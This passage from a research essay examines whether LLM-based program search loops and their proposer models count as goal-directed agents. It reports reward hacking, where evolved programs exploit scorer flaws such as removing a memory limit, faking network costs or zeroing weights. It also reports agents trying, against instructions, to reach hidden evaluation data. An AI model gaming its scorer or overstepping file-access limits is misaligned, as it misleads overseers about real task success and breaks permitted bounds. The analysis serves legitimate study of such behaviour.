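If the baseline gives every sequence of actions the same probability, a contrived goal gets more bits than any natural one over a long enough run, as a commenter on *PreDCA* noted. One such goal is "write exactly what this proposer writes". Describing it takes no more bits than describing the proposer, but the chance of matching the proposer at random shrinks with each additional token.

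The first part of the remedy is to use a *simplicity prior* as the baseline, as Kosoy and Appel suggest in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Under this prior, each extra bit in a policy's shortest description roughly halves the policy's probability. The second part, also from Kosoy, is to subtract $K(U)$, the number of bits needed to describe the utility function, which gives a net score of $g(\pi \mid U) - K(U)$. For the contrived goal, $K(U)$ is about as large as $g(\pi \mid U)$, so the net score is close to zero. A later version, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), searches over all computable utility functions and over different priors about the environment. Kosoy interprets the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

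Suppose the goal of a program search loop is a high score from a known scorer. A very simple policy that runs the scorer on every program up to some maximum length and returns the best does at least as well as any loop. Describing this policy takes $K(U)$ bits for the scorer and about $c$ bits for a few extra instructions. A policy drawn from the simplicity prior therefore does at least as well as the loop with probability of at least about $2^{-(K(U)+c)}$. The basic formula subtracts $K(U)$, so it gives the loop at most about $c$ bits, however good its programs are.

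No real computer could finish that exhaustive search, but the simplicity prior doesn't account for computing time. Kosoy expects to replace it with a prior that accounts for limited resources. With such a prior, good policies that run in a reasonable time could be rare, and the loop could score much higher. Nobody can calculate $K(U)$ exactly, however. Xu and Rivera describe their ratio of policy likelihoods as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's measure and easier to compute.

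### A table of good answers

The part that contributes the most bits of optimization need not be the agent. Suppose an engineer replaces the proposer with a table that lists the best program anyone has found for each task. The table supplies every bit of the result, perhaps hundreds of them, and selection and feedback add none because the table returns the same program every time. But the table does no searching. The people or machines that found the programs did the optimizing, and if someone swapped the scorer for a task, the table would still return the same program.

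A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about intelligence. If the village idiot learned the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, he would have more optimization power than Einstein, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

Yudkowsky's account partly guards against this mistake. As with Dennett's lectern, we can explain a coin that always lands heads without attributing a desire to it. Yudkowsky also describes a Toyota Corolla as an optimized object. Such an object need not optimize anything itself, and the table is optimized in the same sense.

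Kosoy's measure doesn't rule out the table, since it depends only on what a policy does in each situation. A table that matched the loop's response to every possible scorer would have the same policy and get the same score in bits. *Goals and short descriptions* points out that most lookup tables can't be compressed, so this one would be impossibly large. Someone reading the code could therefore still easily tell it from a search procedure.

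A frozen proposer resembles the table in that much of its advantage over random text comes from training on code that people had already written and tested. But it does more than recall answers. In the $20 experiments, the models' training data ended several months before AlphaEvolve's results came out, and the method that showed the model earlier programs still matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems.

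A proposer can write good new programs without aiming for a high score. In the example with graded scores, the proposer contributes 4 bits and selection adds 3. After a swap to an unrelated scorer, the proposer contributes nothing and selection still adds 3. Selection makes the smaller contribution at first, but it favors high scores under either scorer. It does this only by comparing numbers, and it would add nothing without varied drafts to compare.

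## Does the loop still reach its target when it is disturbed?

Optimization power depends only on the result, so a table of good answers can represent as many bits of optimization as the search that found them. Interfering with the process while it runs can tell the two apart, because a search may find an erased answer again and a table can't. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) includes this ability to recover in its definition of optimization.

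### Targets, basins and disturbances

Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce its error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it continues from the new number and still reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

An *optimizing system*, on this definition, tends to move towards a small set of states, the *target set*, from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley is a weak example. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, but a barrier would stop it. Moving billiard balls don't qualify, because they come to rest somewhere else if you nudge one. A bottle cap doesn't qualify either. It keeps water in, but a water molecule outside the bottle doesn't tend to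 return.

Flint's definition applies to a whole system, including both what changes and what causes the change. A tree regrows after someone cuts off a branch, but no separate part of it optimizes the rest. Flint compares looking for such a part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The definition also differs from Yudkowsky's optimization power because it excludes improbable results that the system wouldn't return to after a disturbance.

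The state of a program search loop includes the contents of its archive, its code, the proposer's weights and the computers that run it. The target set contains the states in which the archive holds a program that scores above some threshold. An observer has to choose the threshold, because nobody knows the best possible score on an open problem. The basin contains every state from which the loop would reach the target set within its budget.

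Flint also considers how easily an observer can separate the engine from its object, and how small a change would give the system a new target. A robot that carries a vase to a certain spot can cope if someone moves the vase, but cutting one wire may disable the robot, and changing a few numbers in its memory would make it take the vase elsewhere. A program search loop resembles the robot, with the archive as the vase, but its engine and object are harder to separate because the loop builds its prompts from the archive. Damage to the archive therefore also changes what the proposer writes.

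### Disturbing the two-edit loop

The two-edit loop keeps nothing between rounds, so there is no progress to disturb. Suppose we add an archive that holds one edit, called the champion. In each round the proposer writes four drafts, and the best one replaces the champion if it scores higher. The scorer scores A edits 1 and B edits 0, so the target set contains the states in which the champion is an A edit.

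| Disturbance | Champion at the start | Champion is A after one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the champion with a B | B | 97.4% | over 99.99% |
| The same, with a proposer that writes A only 10% of the time | B | 34.4% | 98.5% |
| One score in ten is wrong, and the loop stores the champion's score | B | 90.2% | 93.1% |
| One score in ten is wrong, and the loop rescores the champion every round | B | 81.2% | 99.2% |
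| The selection rule keeps a random draft every round | A | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| The selection rule keeps the lowest score | A | 13.0% | under 0.01% |
| The scorer prefers B, and the loop rescores the champion | A | 13.0% | under 0.01% |

The loop replaces a lost champion almost immediately. A poor proposer can still succeed given enough rounds, as long as it sometimes writes an A. Wrong scores do lasting damage when the loop stores them. If a B mistakenly receives a score of 1, it stays champion forever, because no later draft can score higher.

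Random selection leaves the loop with no target beyond the kinds of programs the proposer tends to write, while the last two disturbances give it a different target. Flint similarly distinguishes damage that disables a robot from a flipped sign in its code that makes it push a ball uphill instead of downhill. Flint suggests that a system whose target can change in this way, without the system becoming less robust, may be close to what people mean by an agent.

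### Lost programs and poor starting points

A real loop is less likely to recover from losing its best program if the original discovery was lucky. Only about 3% of FunSearch's runs found the 512-point cap set, so if someone emptied the archive after a success, a new run would have about the same small chance of matching it.

No one seems to have deleted the best programs mid-run and measured the recovery. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar at the start of a search by filling the archive with programs from earlier runs, using either the whole collection or all but the top 20%. The search still made progress from the reduced collection, but how the programs were divided among islands mattered more. Grouping similar programs together, while sharing some of the best between groups, gave better final results than dividing them at random.

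The most extreme version of this disturbance is to empty the archive after every draft, which turns the loop into independent sampling. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared loops with independent sampling at equal numbers of tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. One proposal in a loop used about as many tokens as six independent samples, largely because its prompt contained earlier programs. After the researchers removed programs that exploited the scorers, the loops' advantage was 5% or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and loop design. In the other three, all on the same geometry problem, it was 23% to 28%. On most of these tasks, then, losing the archive would do little harm, because the proposer can write nearly as good a program from the task description alone.

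A bad starting program can do more harm. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes searches for a rule that decides which parts of a long text a language model can drop from memory. One search started from a rule that used a single signal and was very different from the best known rules. After 500 rounds, the search's best candidate scored 6.2 points on the first test, but it needed 45 to enter the archive.

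Five other searches, totaling 2,500 rounds, started from a rule that used five signals. The proposer could see 17 signals, but no program in these searches used any of the three that the best known rule uses. The researchers then rewrote the starting code to name those three signals. A 500-round search from the new code reached 90.1 points, close to the best rule's 91.2. The basin of attraction was therefore small, and the researchers had to move the search into it.

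### Weaker proposers and noisy scores

If someone replaces the proposer during a run, the best score won't fall, because the archive keeps the best program. This only requires storage, so the more informative test of goal-directedness is whether the loop can still improve the score after the replacement.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of changing the proposer varies by task. They ran OpenEvolve on eight tasks with two versions of Google's Gemini Flash model, letting each propose the same number of programs. The newer version produced the better result on four tasks, and the older one on the other four. However, neither proposer was extremely weak. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that a single small model did significantly worse than a mix of models in which the system adjusted how often it used each one during the search.

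Noise in the scores is harder to repair, because selection favours candidates whose scores are too high. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of this effect. Suppose that the true effects of $K$ candidates vary with standard deviation $s$, and that each measured effect has an independent random error with standard deviation $e$. If the loop uses fresh test items and the distributions are normal, the best-looking candidate's gain is overstated on average by

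$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.03 for four candidates. If $s$ and $e$ are both 5 percentage points, the best of four looks 3.6 points better than it is. Doubling the error to 10 points raises the overstatement to 9.2.

Hu and Tang tested loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions rather than programs. The final scores were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions the loop hadn't used when there were 16 test items, but only 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. They also found signs that a champion with a lucky score can block later improvements, as in the two-edit loop, but they did not isolate the cause. Drawing new test items every round keeps a lucky score from carrying over to later rounds, but it didn't improve the final result in the one setting where they tried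 it.

Repeated testing measures what a search has found more accurately than a single test. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) used evolutionary search to design combinations of small language models. Scores fell by 5% to 7% when the researchers averaged five tests instead of using one, and the best design after retesting came from a different run than the design that scored highest during the search. A deterministic scorer, such as one that counts bins on fixed packing problems, doesn't have this noise.

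### Two jobs for the selection rule

In a real loop, scores affect both which programs the proposer sees as parents and which program the user receives. Corrupting the choice of parents mainly slows the search. *ShinkaEvolve* compared three ways of choosing parents, and the search improved most slowly when the choice was random. Always building on the best program worked well at first but soon stalled, while a weighted draw that favoured high-scoring programs kept producing improvements.

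*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* showed that choosing at random, without using scores, can be enough during the search on some problems. But the researchers still used scores to pick the best program at the end. Corrupting that final choice could give the user a mediocre program from an archive full of good ones. Reversing it would give the user the worst program, much as swapping the scorer redirects the search.

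### Is the target the score or the task?

The intentional stance predicted that a loop would keep a program that exploited a mistake in its scorer. If the loop's target were the task people had in mind, such a program would be a disturbance in Flint's terms, and the loop would tend to move away from it.

The search for memory-saving rules provides a natural test. After 1,073 rounds, one run had found a legitimate program that scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a program that scored 95.6 had replaced it as the highest-scoring program. The new program had removed the step that limits how much text the model keeps, so it dropped nothing and scored the same as a model with no compression. The run did not keep the legitimate program, which was the better rule. Comments in the file marked the changed code as off limits, but OpenEvolve didn't enforce them.

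Programs from two earlier runs had the same flaw. When the researchers restored the missing step, those programs scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a harder test, where the best known rule scored 84.6. The loop had moved towards the flaw, so the researchers had to change the scorer to reject any program that kept the wrong amount of text.

Oved and colleagues found that exploits can also fill the top ranks of an archive. In the worst run on the transaction-scheduling task, the top 69 programs all left out most of the transactions. Another exploit appeared in the task of sending data between cloud regions. The scorer calculated the cost from network data that the program supplied, so a program could report a cheaper network than the real one. Rerunning the program gave the same false price, and the researchers could detect the problem only by comparing the reported network with the real one.

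Other systems have produced similar results:

- A mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that an AlphaEvolve program had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.
- *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes a search for a way to share work evenly among the specialised parts, or "experts", of a language model. One program achieved a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

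*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) introduces a system in which a second language-model agent reads each candidate that passes the scorer and blocks suspected exploits from becoming parents. This added check should bring the loop's target closer to the intended task, but the loop would still tend to keep any exploit that passed both the scorer and the second agent.

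This supports the view that the loop's target is the score. A larger system that includes the users may target the task, because the users notice exploits, rewrite the scorer and restart the loop. The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months, often beginning with short runs to find such exploits.

### A search for better misuse detectors

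Scores and tasks can also diverge without any cheating. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. The paper's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search started from a standard design and evaluated about 2,500 designs in one run.

The search closed roughly half of the gap in test error between the starting design and a perfect probe. When the researchers retrained the final design and tested it on the study's main measure, its error was 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the starting design. This improvement was smaller than they had expected from the search scores.

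Kramár and colleagues attribute part of the early improvement to "climbing randomness". A probe's accuracy depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and some designs scored well because those numbers happened to be favorable. Training each design several times reduced this noise. The search also weighted the types of error differently from the final test, so noise may not explain the whole difference between search and test scores.

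The search score included attacks hidden in very long prompts. The starting design missed 87.9% of these, while the evolved design missed 4.8%. The score did not include known jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to get past a model's safeguards, and the evolved design missed 11.3% of them, up from 2.4%. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize, and running a small search first to find faults in the scorer.

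### Optimization without learning

Even a loop that recovered from every disturbance might not be an agent. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of *The ground of optimization*, argues that the paper's definition describes what mathematicians call an attractor and leaves out learning, an essential part of agency ("agency = optimization + learning"). An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. A ball rolls downhill in any valley, but it couldn't learn to reach the bottom if the laws of physics were different.

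Kosoy thinks this omission matters for safety. Bacteria spread robustly, and runaway global warming would also count as an optimizing system, so ignoring learning puts the risks from AI in the same category as pandemics and climate change, even though AI risks require very different solutions. Kosoy also prefers utility functions to target sets, because outcomes can be better or worse by degrees. Utility functions suit program search, where a score of 90 is usually better than 80 even if both fall short of the threshold.

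The two-edit loop passes a simple version of Kosoy's test. When the scorer is equally likely to score A or B higher, the loop returns the higher-scoring edit in 92% of rounds, although the proposer has no information about which one that is. A system that chose without trying either edit would be right half the time. Real loops handle far more variety, since the same code can search for cap sets or packing rules. Their archives also let later drafts build on earlier results.

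However, the loop can only query each of these worlds. It submits a program, receives a number and can try again, and the attempt does not change the scorer. A bad program normally wastes only some computing time. An agent in the wider world may get only one chance, and its actions may change the problem or cause permanent damage. Kosoy's review excludes such irreversible mistakes. The loop also gets no information about the world beyond its scorer, such as whether a simulator is out of date.

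Some scorers give too little information to learn from. Suppose there are 100 equally likely edits, of which one scores 1 and the rest score 0. A score of 0 doesn't show which edit to try next, so four drafts would find the right edit only 4% of the time, and it would take about 300 to reach 95%. A mathematician using AlphaEvolve had a similar difficulty with a problem about slicing edges with as few hyperplanes as possible. The search easily found the obvious answer but then had no sign of whether it was getting closer to a better one. The mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges. People would then have supplied information that the loop could not get by querying the original scorer.

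Flint holds that some AI systems optimize without being agents. Kosoy notes that Flint's only example, trees, is not AI, and asks for one that is. A program search loop is a plausible example. It reliably moves towards high scores, but in an ordinary run its learning is limited to one scorer, and a new run with an empty archive starts from the beginning. Kosoy could reply that the loop is an agent for a narrow class of worlds, since the formula doesn't specify how wide the class must be. Kosoy also expects agency to emerge in any system powerful enough to have a decisive effect on the world, even if nobody designed it as an agent, which the results of today's loops neither confirm nor rule out.

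### What changes when a program is added

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to apply Flint's definition to a single program. A *task* consists of an environment and a target set. A program solves the task if adding it to the environment creates an optimizing system with that target. The program performs better if the system reaches the target faster or withstands more disturbances, and it is more general if it solves a wider range of tasks. Shah calls a program an *optimizing AI* if it solves at least one interesting task.

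Shah noticed that this criterion counts too many systems. Accounting software and its user together tend to produce correct accounts, but the user does much of the correcting. The criterion could also require the system to withstand changes in human behaviour. The loop would meet this requirement during a run, because it continues without human input. It would be less likely to meet it if the task included repairing a flawed scorer.

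The proposal also counts whichever part of the loop is added last as an optimizing AI. If the environment already contains a scorer, an archive and a selection rule, adding the proposer creates an optimizing system, so the proposer counts. If the environment instead contains everything except the selection rule, adding a few lines of code that compare scores has the same effect, so those lines count too. To find out whether the proposer has a goal of its own, an observer would have to study how it behaves across different environments, including some with no selection rule.

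## Is the language model in the loop an agent in its own right?

Even if the loop's goal is a high score, the language model inside it may have a different goal, or none. It might pursue the score, using whatever its prompt reveals about the scorer. It might try to follow the instruction in the prompt, whether or not the scorer rewards the result. Or it might only write the kind of program that usually follows such a prompt in its training data.

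An ordinary run can't distinguish between these possibilities, because the prompt asks for a better program, the scorer rewards better programs, and the most likely next text after a series of improving versions is another improvement.

### Changing the text and the scorer separately

An experimenter can separate the effects of the score and the instruction by changing the scorer and its written description independently. In the resulting two-by-two experiment, the description matches the scorer in two conditions and conflicts with it in the other two. The archive should hold the same programs in all four conditions, because otherwise changing the scorer would also change the examples in the prompt.

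Suppose that the proposer in the two-edit loop follows the text, writing the requested edit 60% of the time.

| Condition | Drafts that suit the scorer | Returned edits that suit the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Text asks for A, scorer prefers A | 0.600 | 0.974 |
| Text asks for B, scorer prefers B | 0.600 | 0.974 |
| Text asks for A, scorer prefers B | 0.400 | 0.870 |
| Text asks for B, scorer prefers A | 0.400 | 0.870 |

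Changing only the scorer has no effect on the proposer's drafts, but it changes the share of A edits that the loop returns by 84 percentage points. Changing only the text changes the share of A edits by 20 points among the drafts and by about 10 points among the returned edits.

The loop can return the higher-scoring edit instead of the one requested in the text only because the proposer often doesn't write the requested edit. If the proposer wrote it more than 84% of the time, a loop with four drafts would return the requested edit more often than the higher-scoring one. At 99%, the loop would need 69 drafts to return the higher-scoring edit half the time.

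Real loops draw many more drafts than that. The search for memory-saving rules was an accidental conflict condition, because the program that exploited its scorer had changed code marked as off limits. This could have happened even if the proposer was not aiming for a high score. If one edit in a thousand changed the off-limits code by accident, there would be a 72% chance of at least one such edit by round 1,264, when the exploit had taken the lead, and selection would keep the result.

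Bhan and colleagues' search for graph constructions had a milder conflict between instruction and scorer. They discouraged edits that reduced a program to pure random search, although their published scorer doesn't penalize such edits. Three of the seven best algorithms they describe still make random changes, but each combines them with an orderly repair step. The instruction may have had some influence, though only a comparison run without it could show how much.

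The two-by-two experiment doesn't distinguish following an instruction from writing a likely continuation. Developers train language models on many examples of requests followed by compliance, so asking for B makes B a more likely continuation. An experimenter could put the two in conflict by filling the prompt with A edits and then asking for B.

### Showing the proposer its past scores

A proposer can pursue a score only if it has some information about the scorer. In the two-edit loop it receives no scores, so even a model aimed at a high score would have to guess. The experiment therefore needs a third factor, in which the prompt lists the same earlier edits with true scores, reversed scores or no scores. A proposer that adapts within the prompt will propose different edits depending on these scores, even though its weights stay the same.

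Suppose the text asks for A, the scorer prefers B, and displayed scores shift the proposer 10 percentage points toward the option they favor. The proposer then writes B in 40% of drafts without scores, 50% with true scores and 30% with reversed scores. The loop returns B in 87.0%, 93.8% and 76.0% of rounds respectively. The experimenter should compare the drafts rather than the returned edits, because the loop selects by the true scores in all three cases.

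Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran a similar experiment on coding problems and a text-based science game. They showed a model its earlier attempts at a task, each with a reward, and then reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or removed them. The model did better with its earlier attempts in the prompt than without them. Randomizing or removing the rewards made almost no difference, and reversing them lowered performance only slightly.

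In a second test on coding problems, six models received a fixed set of five attempts per problem. True rewards led to better results than reversed rewards, random rewards and a prompt without attempts in only 14 of 360 combinations of problem and model. In another 133, the attempts helped, but true rewards did not beat both kinds of false reward. In the remaining 213, the attempts didn't help. The count of 14 may be a little low because a tie between true and false rewards counted as no advantage.

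Kwon and colleagues also measured how often a model copied an attempt outright. Showing it ten attempts raised the share of outputs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. As expected, rewards made the model more likely to copy good attempts and less likely to copy bad ones, but the largest such effect on an attempt's probability was only about 14% of the effect of showing a bad attempt at all. With an instruction to try something different, the copying rate was still about 30%. In this setting, the examples influenced the model more than either the score or the instruction did.

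The order of the examples mattered more than their rewards. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list made the model copy it 13.2% of the time, up from 3.0%. FunSearch's prompt also puts the stronger parent last, just before the function the model has to write. If its proposer responded to order in the same way, the prompt-building code could steer it towards the better program without the proposer having quality as a goal.

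Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave models their own earlier answers with numerical rewards, along with instructions to explore new answers or build on the best ones. Answers improved as the history grew, and performance dropped when they left the rewards out. They regard this as reinforcement learning within the prompt.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter. Song and colleagues gave the model as much history as it could read, while Kwon and colleagues showed at most ten attempts. For arithmetic puzzles and creative writing, Song and colleagues had the model generate its own rewards, which carry no information about an outside scorer. Kwon and colleagues report that their result holds when the model is explicitly told to explore or exploit, but they didn't test very large models, so a strong proposer may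 respond more to scores than theirs did.

### Numbers and explanations

Proposers respond much more clearly when the prompt explains what went wrong. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared loops that improve either short Python functions or written instructions for another model. They varied the feedback the proposer received and whether each edit started from the best candidate so far or from the original.

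| What the proposer received | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| The original, with no feedback | 0.515 |
| The original, with its score and four failures | 0.633 |
| The best candidate so far, with its score and four failures | 0.946 |

One task was to sort messages into queues whose names appeared only in the feedback. Accuracy was zero without feedback and 0.500 when the feedback showed four failures. If the experimenters had renamed the queues in the scorer, the feedback would have contained the new names, and the proposer would presumably have used them. It would then have been adapting within the prompt, but most of the accumulated improvement in these experiments was stored in the inherited candidate.

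The same feedback could lower the proposer's score. On a task that involved reading durations in different formats, a proposer that always edited the original program wrote code for the formats in the four failures shown in the feedback and neglected the others. Accuracy fell from 0.633 without feedback to 0.562 with it. The prompt also gave the overall score and the number of further failures, so the proposer had reason to look beyond the four examples.

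In another task, the proposer had to write instructions for classifying bank customers' questions into 12 categories. Its best instructions named 5.6 of the categories on average. Yang and Shi then added a sentence telling the proposer to copy every relevant fact into the instructions because the classifying model would never see the feedback. The average rose to 11.7 categories, and accuracy rose from 0.372 to 0.856. The added sentence gave the proposer information as well as an instruction, so the improvement doesn't show that the proposer cared about following instructions and not about the score. A proposer that wanted a high score might have left out categories because it wrongly assumed that the classifier could already see them.

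*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) also found that adding written suggestions to a score worked better than giving the score alone. Its loop uses a language model as the judge. When the judge's suggestions were removed, the result on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.85 to 54.30.

### Tests of goal-directedness in language models

Everitt and colleagues used their measure, which compares a model's results with what its abilities allow, on several block-building tasks. In one task, a model builds the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can't see the blocks' heights, but it can measure each block any number of times, with a typical error of 10%.

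To work out how well each model could do, the researchers simulated a builder that made the same measuring errors as the model and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

The tests covered eight models in March and April 2025, and most didn't make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the estimate was one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of the simulated builder's. These models are now far behind the best, so the method is more useful than the scores.

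Arghal and colleagues combined tests of behaviour with measurements of a model's internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, which is evidence against a simple habit such as always moving right. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

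The model also moved towards keys that had no use. After the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A habit from training can therefore interfere with the goal in the prompt, even when the model usually reaches that goal.

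They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average they placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On the reconstructed map, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal, including 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. So the model could have made some of these errors by pursuing the right goal with a poor map.

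This evidence is only suggestive. Some wrong moves would be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance, and on average the real grid explained the model's moves better than the reconstructed one. Changing the internal activity affected the moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so they haven't established that the model uses the information the probes found. Rajcic and Søgaard also question the broader assumption that goals correspond to distinct internal states that a probe can detect.

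Neither study shows what a model pursues when a loop prompts it for one edit at a time. In both, the goal in the prompt was also the researchers' measure of success, so the studies cover only the two conditions in which the prompt and the scorer agree. Everitt and colleagues' method also needs a task with several steps, and a proposer that returns a single edit has no step equivalent to measuring a block again.

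The gridworld is closer to the proposer's task, because the model chooses one move at a time. But every move takes effect, and the map shows where the goal is. A proposer isn't shown where the best program lies, and it receives the result of an edit only if a later prompt includes it. To study a proposer in the same way, researchers could train a probe to predict a program's score from the model's activity just before it writes the program. They could then alter that activity and see whether the proposals changed.

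### A model that answers one request at a time

The standard proposer keeps no memory between requests and its weights are frozen, so any goal it pursues has to fit within a single reply.

However, the model can do a lot of work in a single reply. When Peng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model wrote an average of 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, most of them reasoning. It could use that reasoning to consider several edits and reject all but one.

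Suppose the proposer in the two-edit loop generates four candidate edits in its reasoning before each draft and writes the one that best fits the text. It then writes the requested edit 97.4% of the time instead of 60%. Its MEG for following the text rises from 0.02 nats to 0.57, as high as the whole loop's MEG when the scorer prefers A. The causal test still finds no agent in a single round, because the weights haven't changed. MEG is therefore the test most likely to give a different result for a proposer that reasons.

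Better reasoning would also make the loop less responsive to the scorer when the scorer conflicts with the text. In that case, only 2.6% of this proposer's drafts suit the scorer, so a loop with four drafts returns the edit that suits the scorer 9.9% of the time, down from 87.0%.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

AgenticEvolve, Peng and colleagues' own system, keeps the model in one conversation for the whole search. The model can edit its program, run up to ten test scripts of its own before each submission, and look up any earlier program. It also selects which program to build on, which ordinary code does in most loops.

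In one bin-packing run, the model generated 400 packing problems and found that bins with too little space left for any item accounted for 58% of the waste under the best-fit rule. It estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, turned the estimate into a new packing rule, and adjusted the rule using its own problems. On the scorer's hidden problems, its first submission reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4%.

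Across three language models, AgenticEvolve's final programs used 3.4% to 4.5% more bins than the minimum. With experiments disabled, the range was 5.5% to 6.3%, close to OpenEvolve's 5.5% to 6.1%. The version without experiments still kept the lasting conversation, so most of the improvement over OpenEvolve seems to come from the experiments.

The lasting conversation matters more to the causal test. Given the same conversation so far, the frozen model would choose its next step with the same probabilities under any scorer. But if an observer treats the whole conversation as one unit, its later submissions can depend on the scores of earlier ones. If its final program is the decision and the score is the utility, the graph has the same shape as the coarse graph of a program search loop. The causal test would probably identify the conversation as an agent, and it would need no outside selection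 rule to choose parent programs. It also comes closer to Everitt's informal idea of a "proper agent", because it can adapt without retraining.

The two-by-two experiment would be especially informative here. An experimenter could secretly change the item sizes in the scorer so that they no longer matched the range given in the task description. In the run described above, the model first checked that best fit performed about as well on its own problems as in the official evaluation, which might have exposed such a mismatch. A model that then kept optimizing for the described sizes would be following the text, while one that used its scores to work out the real sizes would be pursuing the score.

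Peng and colleagues report that some models tried to reach hidden data through test scripts and candidate programs, even though their instructions told them not to touch files outside their working directory. An audit found that none succeeded. The models may have been pursuing the score against instructions, or repeating a habit learned from programmers who look for data files whenever they start a task. The first explanation would be more plausible if the attempts became rarer when the hidden data could not affect the score.

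Other behaviour fits a more limited goal than maximising the score. On a set of equation-discovery problems, 33 of 36 agents stopped making tool calls after 2 to 21 submissions, although each was allowed up to 333. The selected equations met the accuracy target on all twelve problems. An agent aiming only for a good equation had reason to stop, though a score maximiser might have continued.

### A proposer that trains during the search

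In other systems, the scorer's ratings are used to train the proposer. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which trains a language model on a single problem while trying to solve it. The model writes 512 candidate programs, the scorer rates them, and a training step makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The system repeats this 50 times and keeps an archive of earlier programs. EvoTune, MiGrATe and ThetaEvolve train their models during the search in similar ways.

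The causal test changes its answer for this proposer, because a different scorer leads to different weights. The training rule also shows what happens when the scorer gives every program the same number. For a program $a$ with score $R(a)$, the strength of the push towards it is

$$A(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{E[e^{\beta R}]} - 1 - \lambda \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(a)}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours the best programs, $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the original model. The last term penalises large departures from the original model. If all scores are equal, whatever their value, the fraction is 1 and cancels the −1. The scorer then has no effect on the weights, so the proposer's response disappears when its programs can't affect their scores, as the causal test requires of a decision.

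Suppose that each training step in the two-edit loop doubles the odds that the proposer writes the higher-scoring edit. If B scores higher, five steps raise the proposer's share of B drafts from 40% to 95.5% and its MEG from 0.02 to 0.51 nats. If someone then freezes the weights and switches to a scorer that gives A the higher score, the proposer still writes B 95.5% of the time, and the loop returns A in only 17% of rounds, compared with 97.4% before training. Training has given the proposer a preference for B that it would carry into other loops, but it can adapt to a new scorer only if training continues.

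A comparison on a real problem, writing fast code for a graphics processor, shows how training and the archive work together. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Runtime of the best program, in microseconds | Builds on earlier programs | Starts from scratch each time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights train during the search | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Weights stay frozen | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Training reduced the runtime by about 1% without earlier programs to build on and by 42% with them. The archive alone reduced it by 61%, so the part that adapts in the causal sense need not contribute most to the result. These figures come from one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that further tuning might improve the weaker versions.

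TTT-Discover also trains its proposer on an unusual objective, $\log E[e^{\beta R}]$, which favours a high best score over a high average. A proposer that always scores 0.5 has a higher average than one that scores 1 in a tenth of its attempts and 0 in the rest, but with $\beta = 10$ the objective is 5.0 for the first and 7.7 for the second. An observer using MEG should therefore test the utility function $e^{\beta R}$ as well as the score. Otherwise, a proposer that takes risks to find one excellent program could appear to be hardly pursuing the score.

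*Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a system in which a small guidance model suggests high-level changes and a much larger model turns them into code. Only the guidance model is trained. The causal test could then identify the guidance model and its training as an agent that pursues the score, while the larger model's rule stays fixed. If the larger model follows the suggestions, a new scorer will change the code it writes only by changing the instructions it receives.

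## What is the case that neither the loop nor the proposer is an agent?

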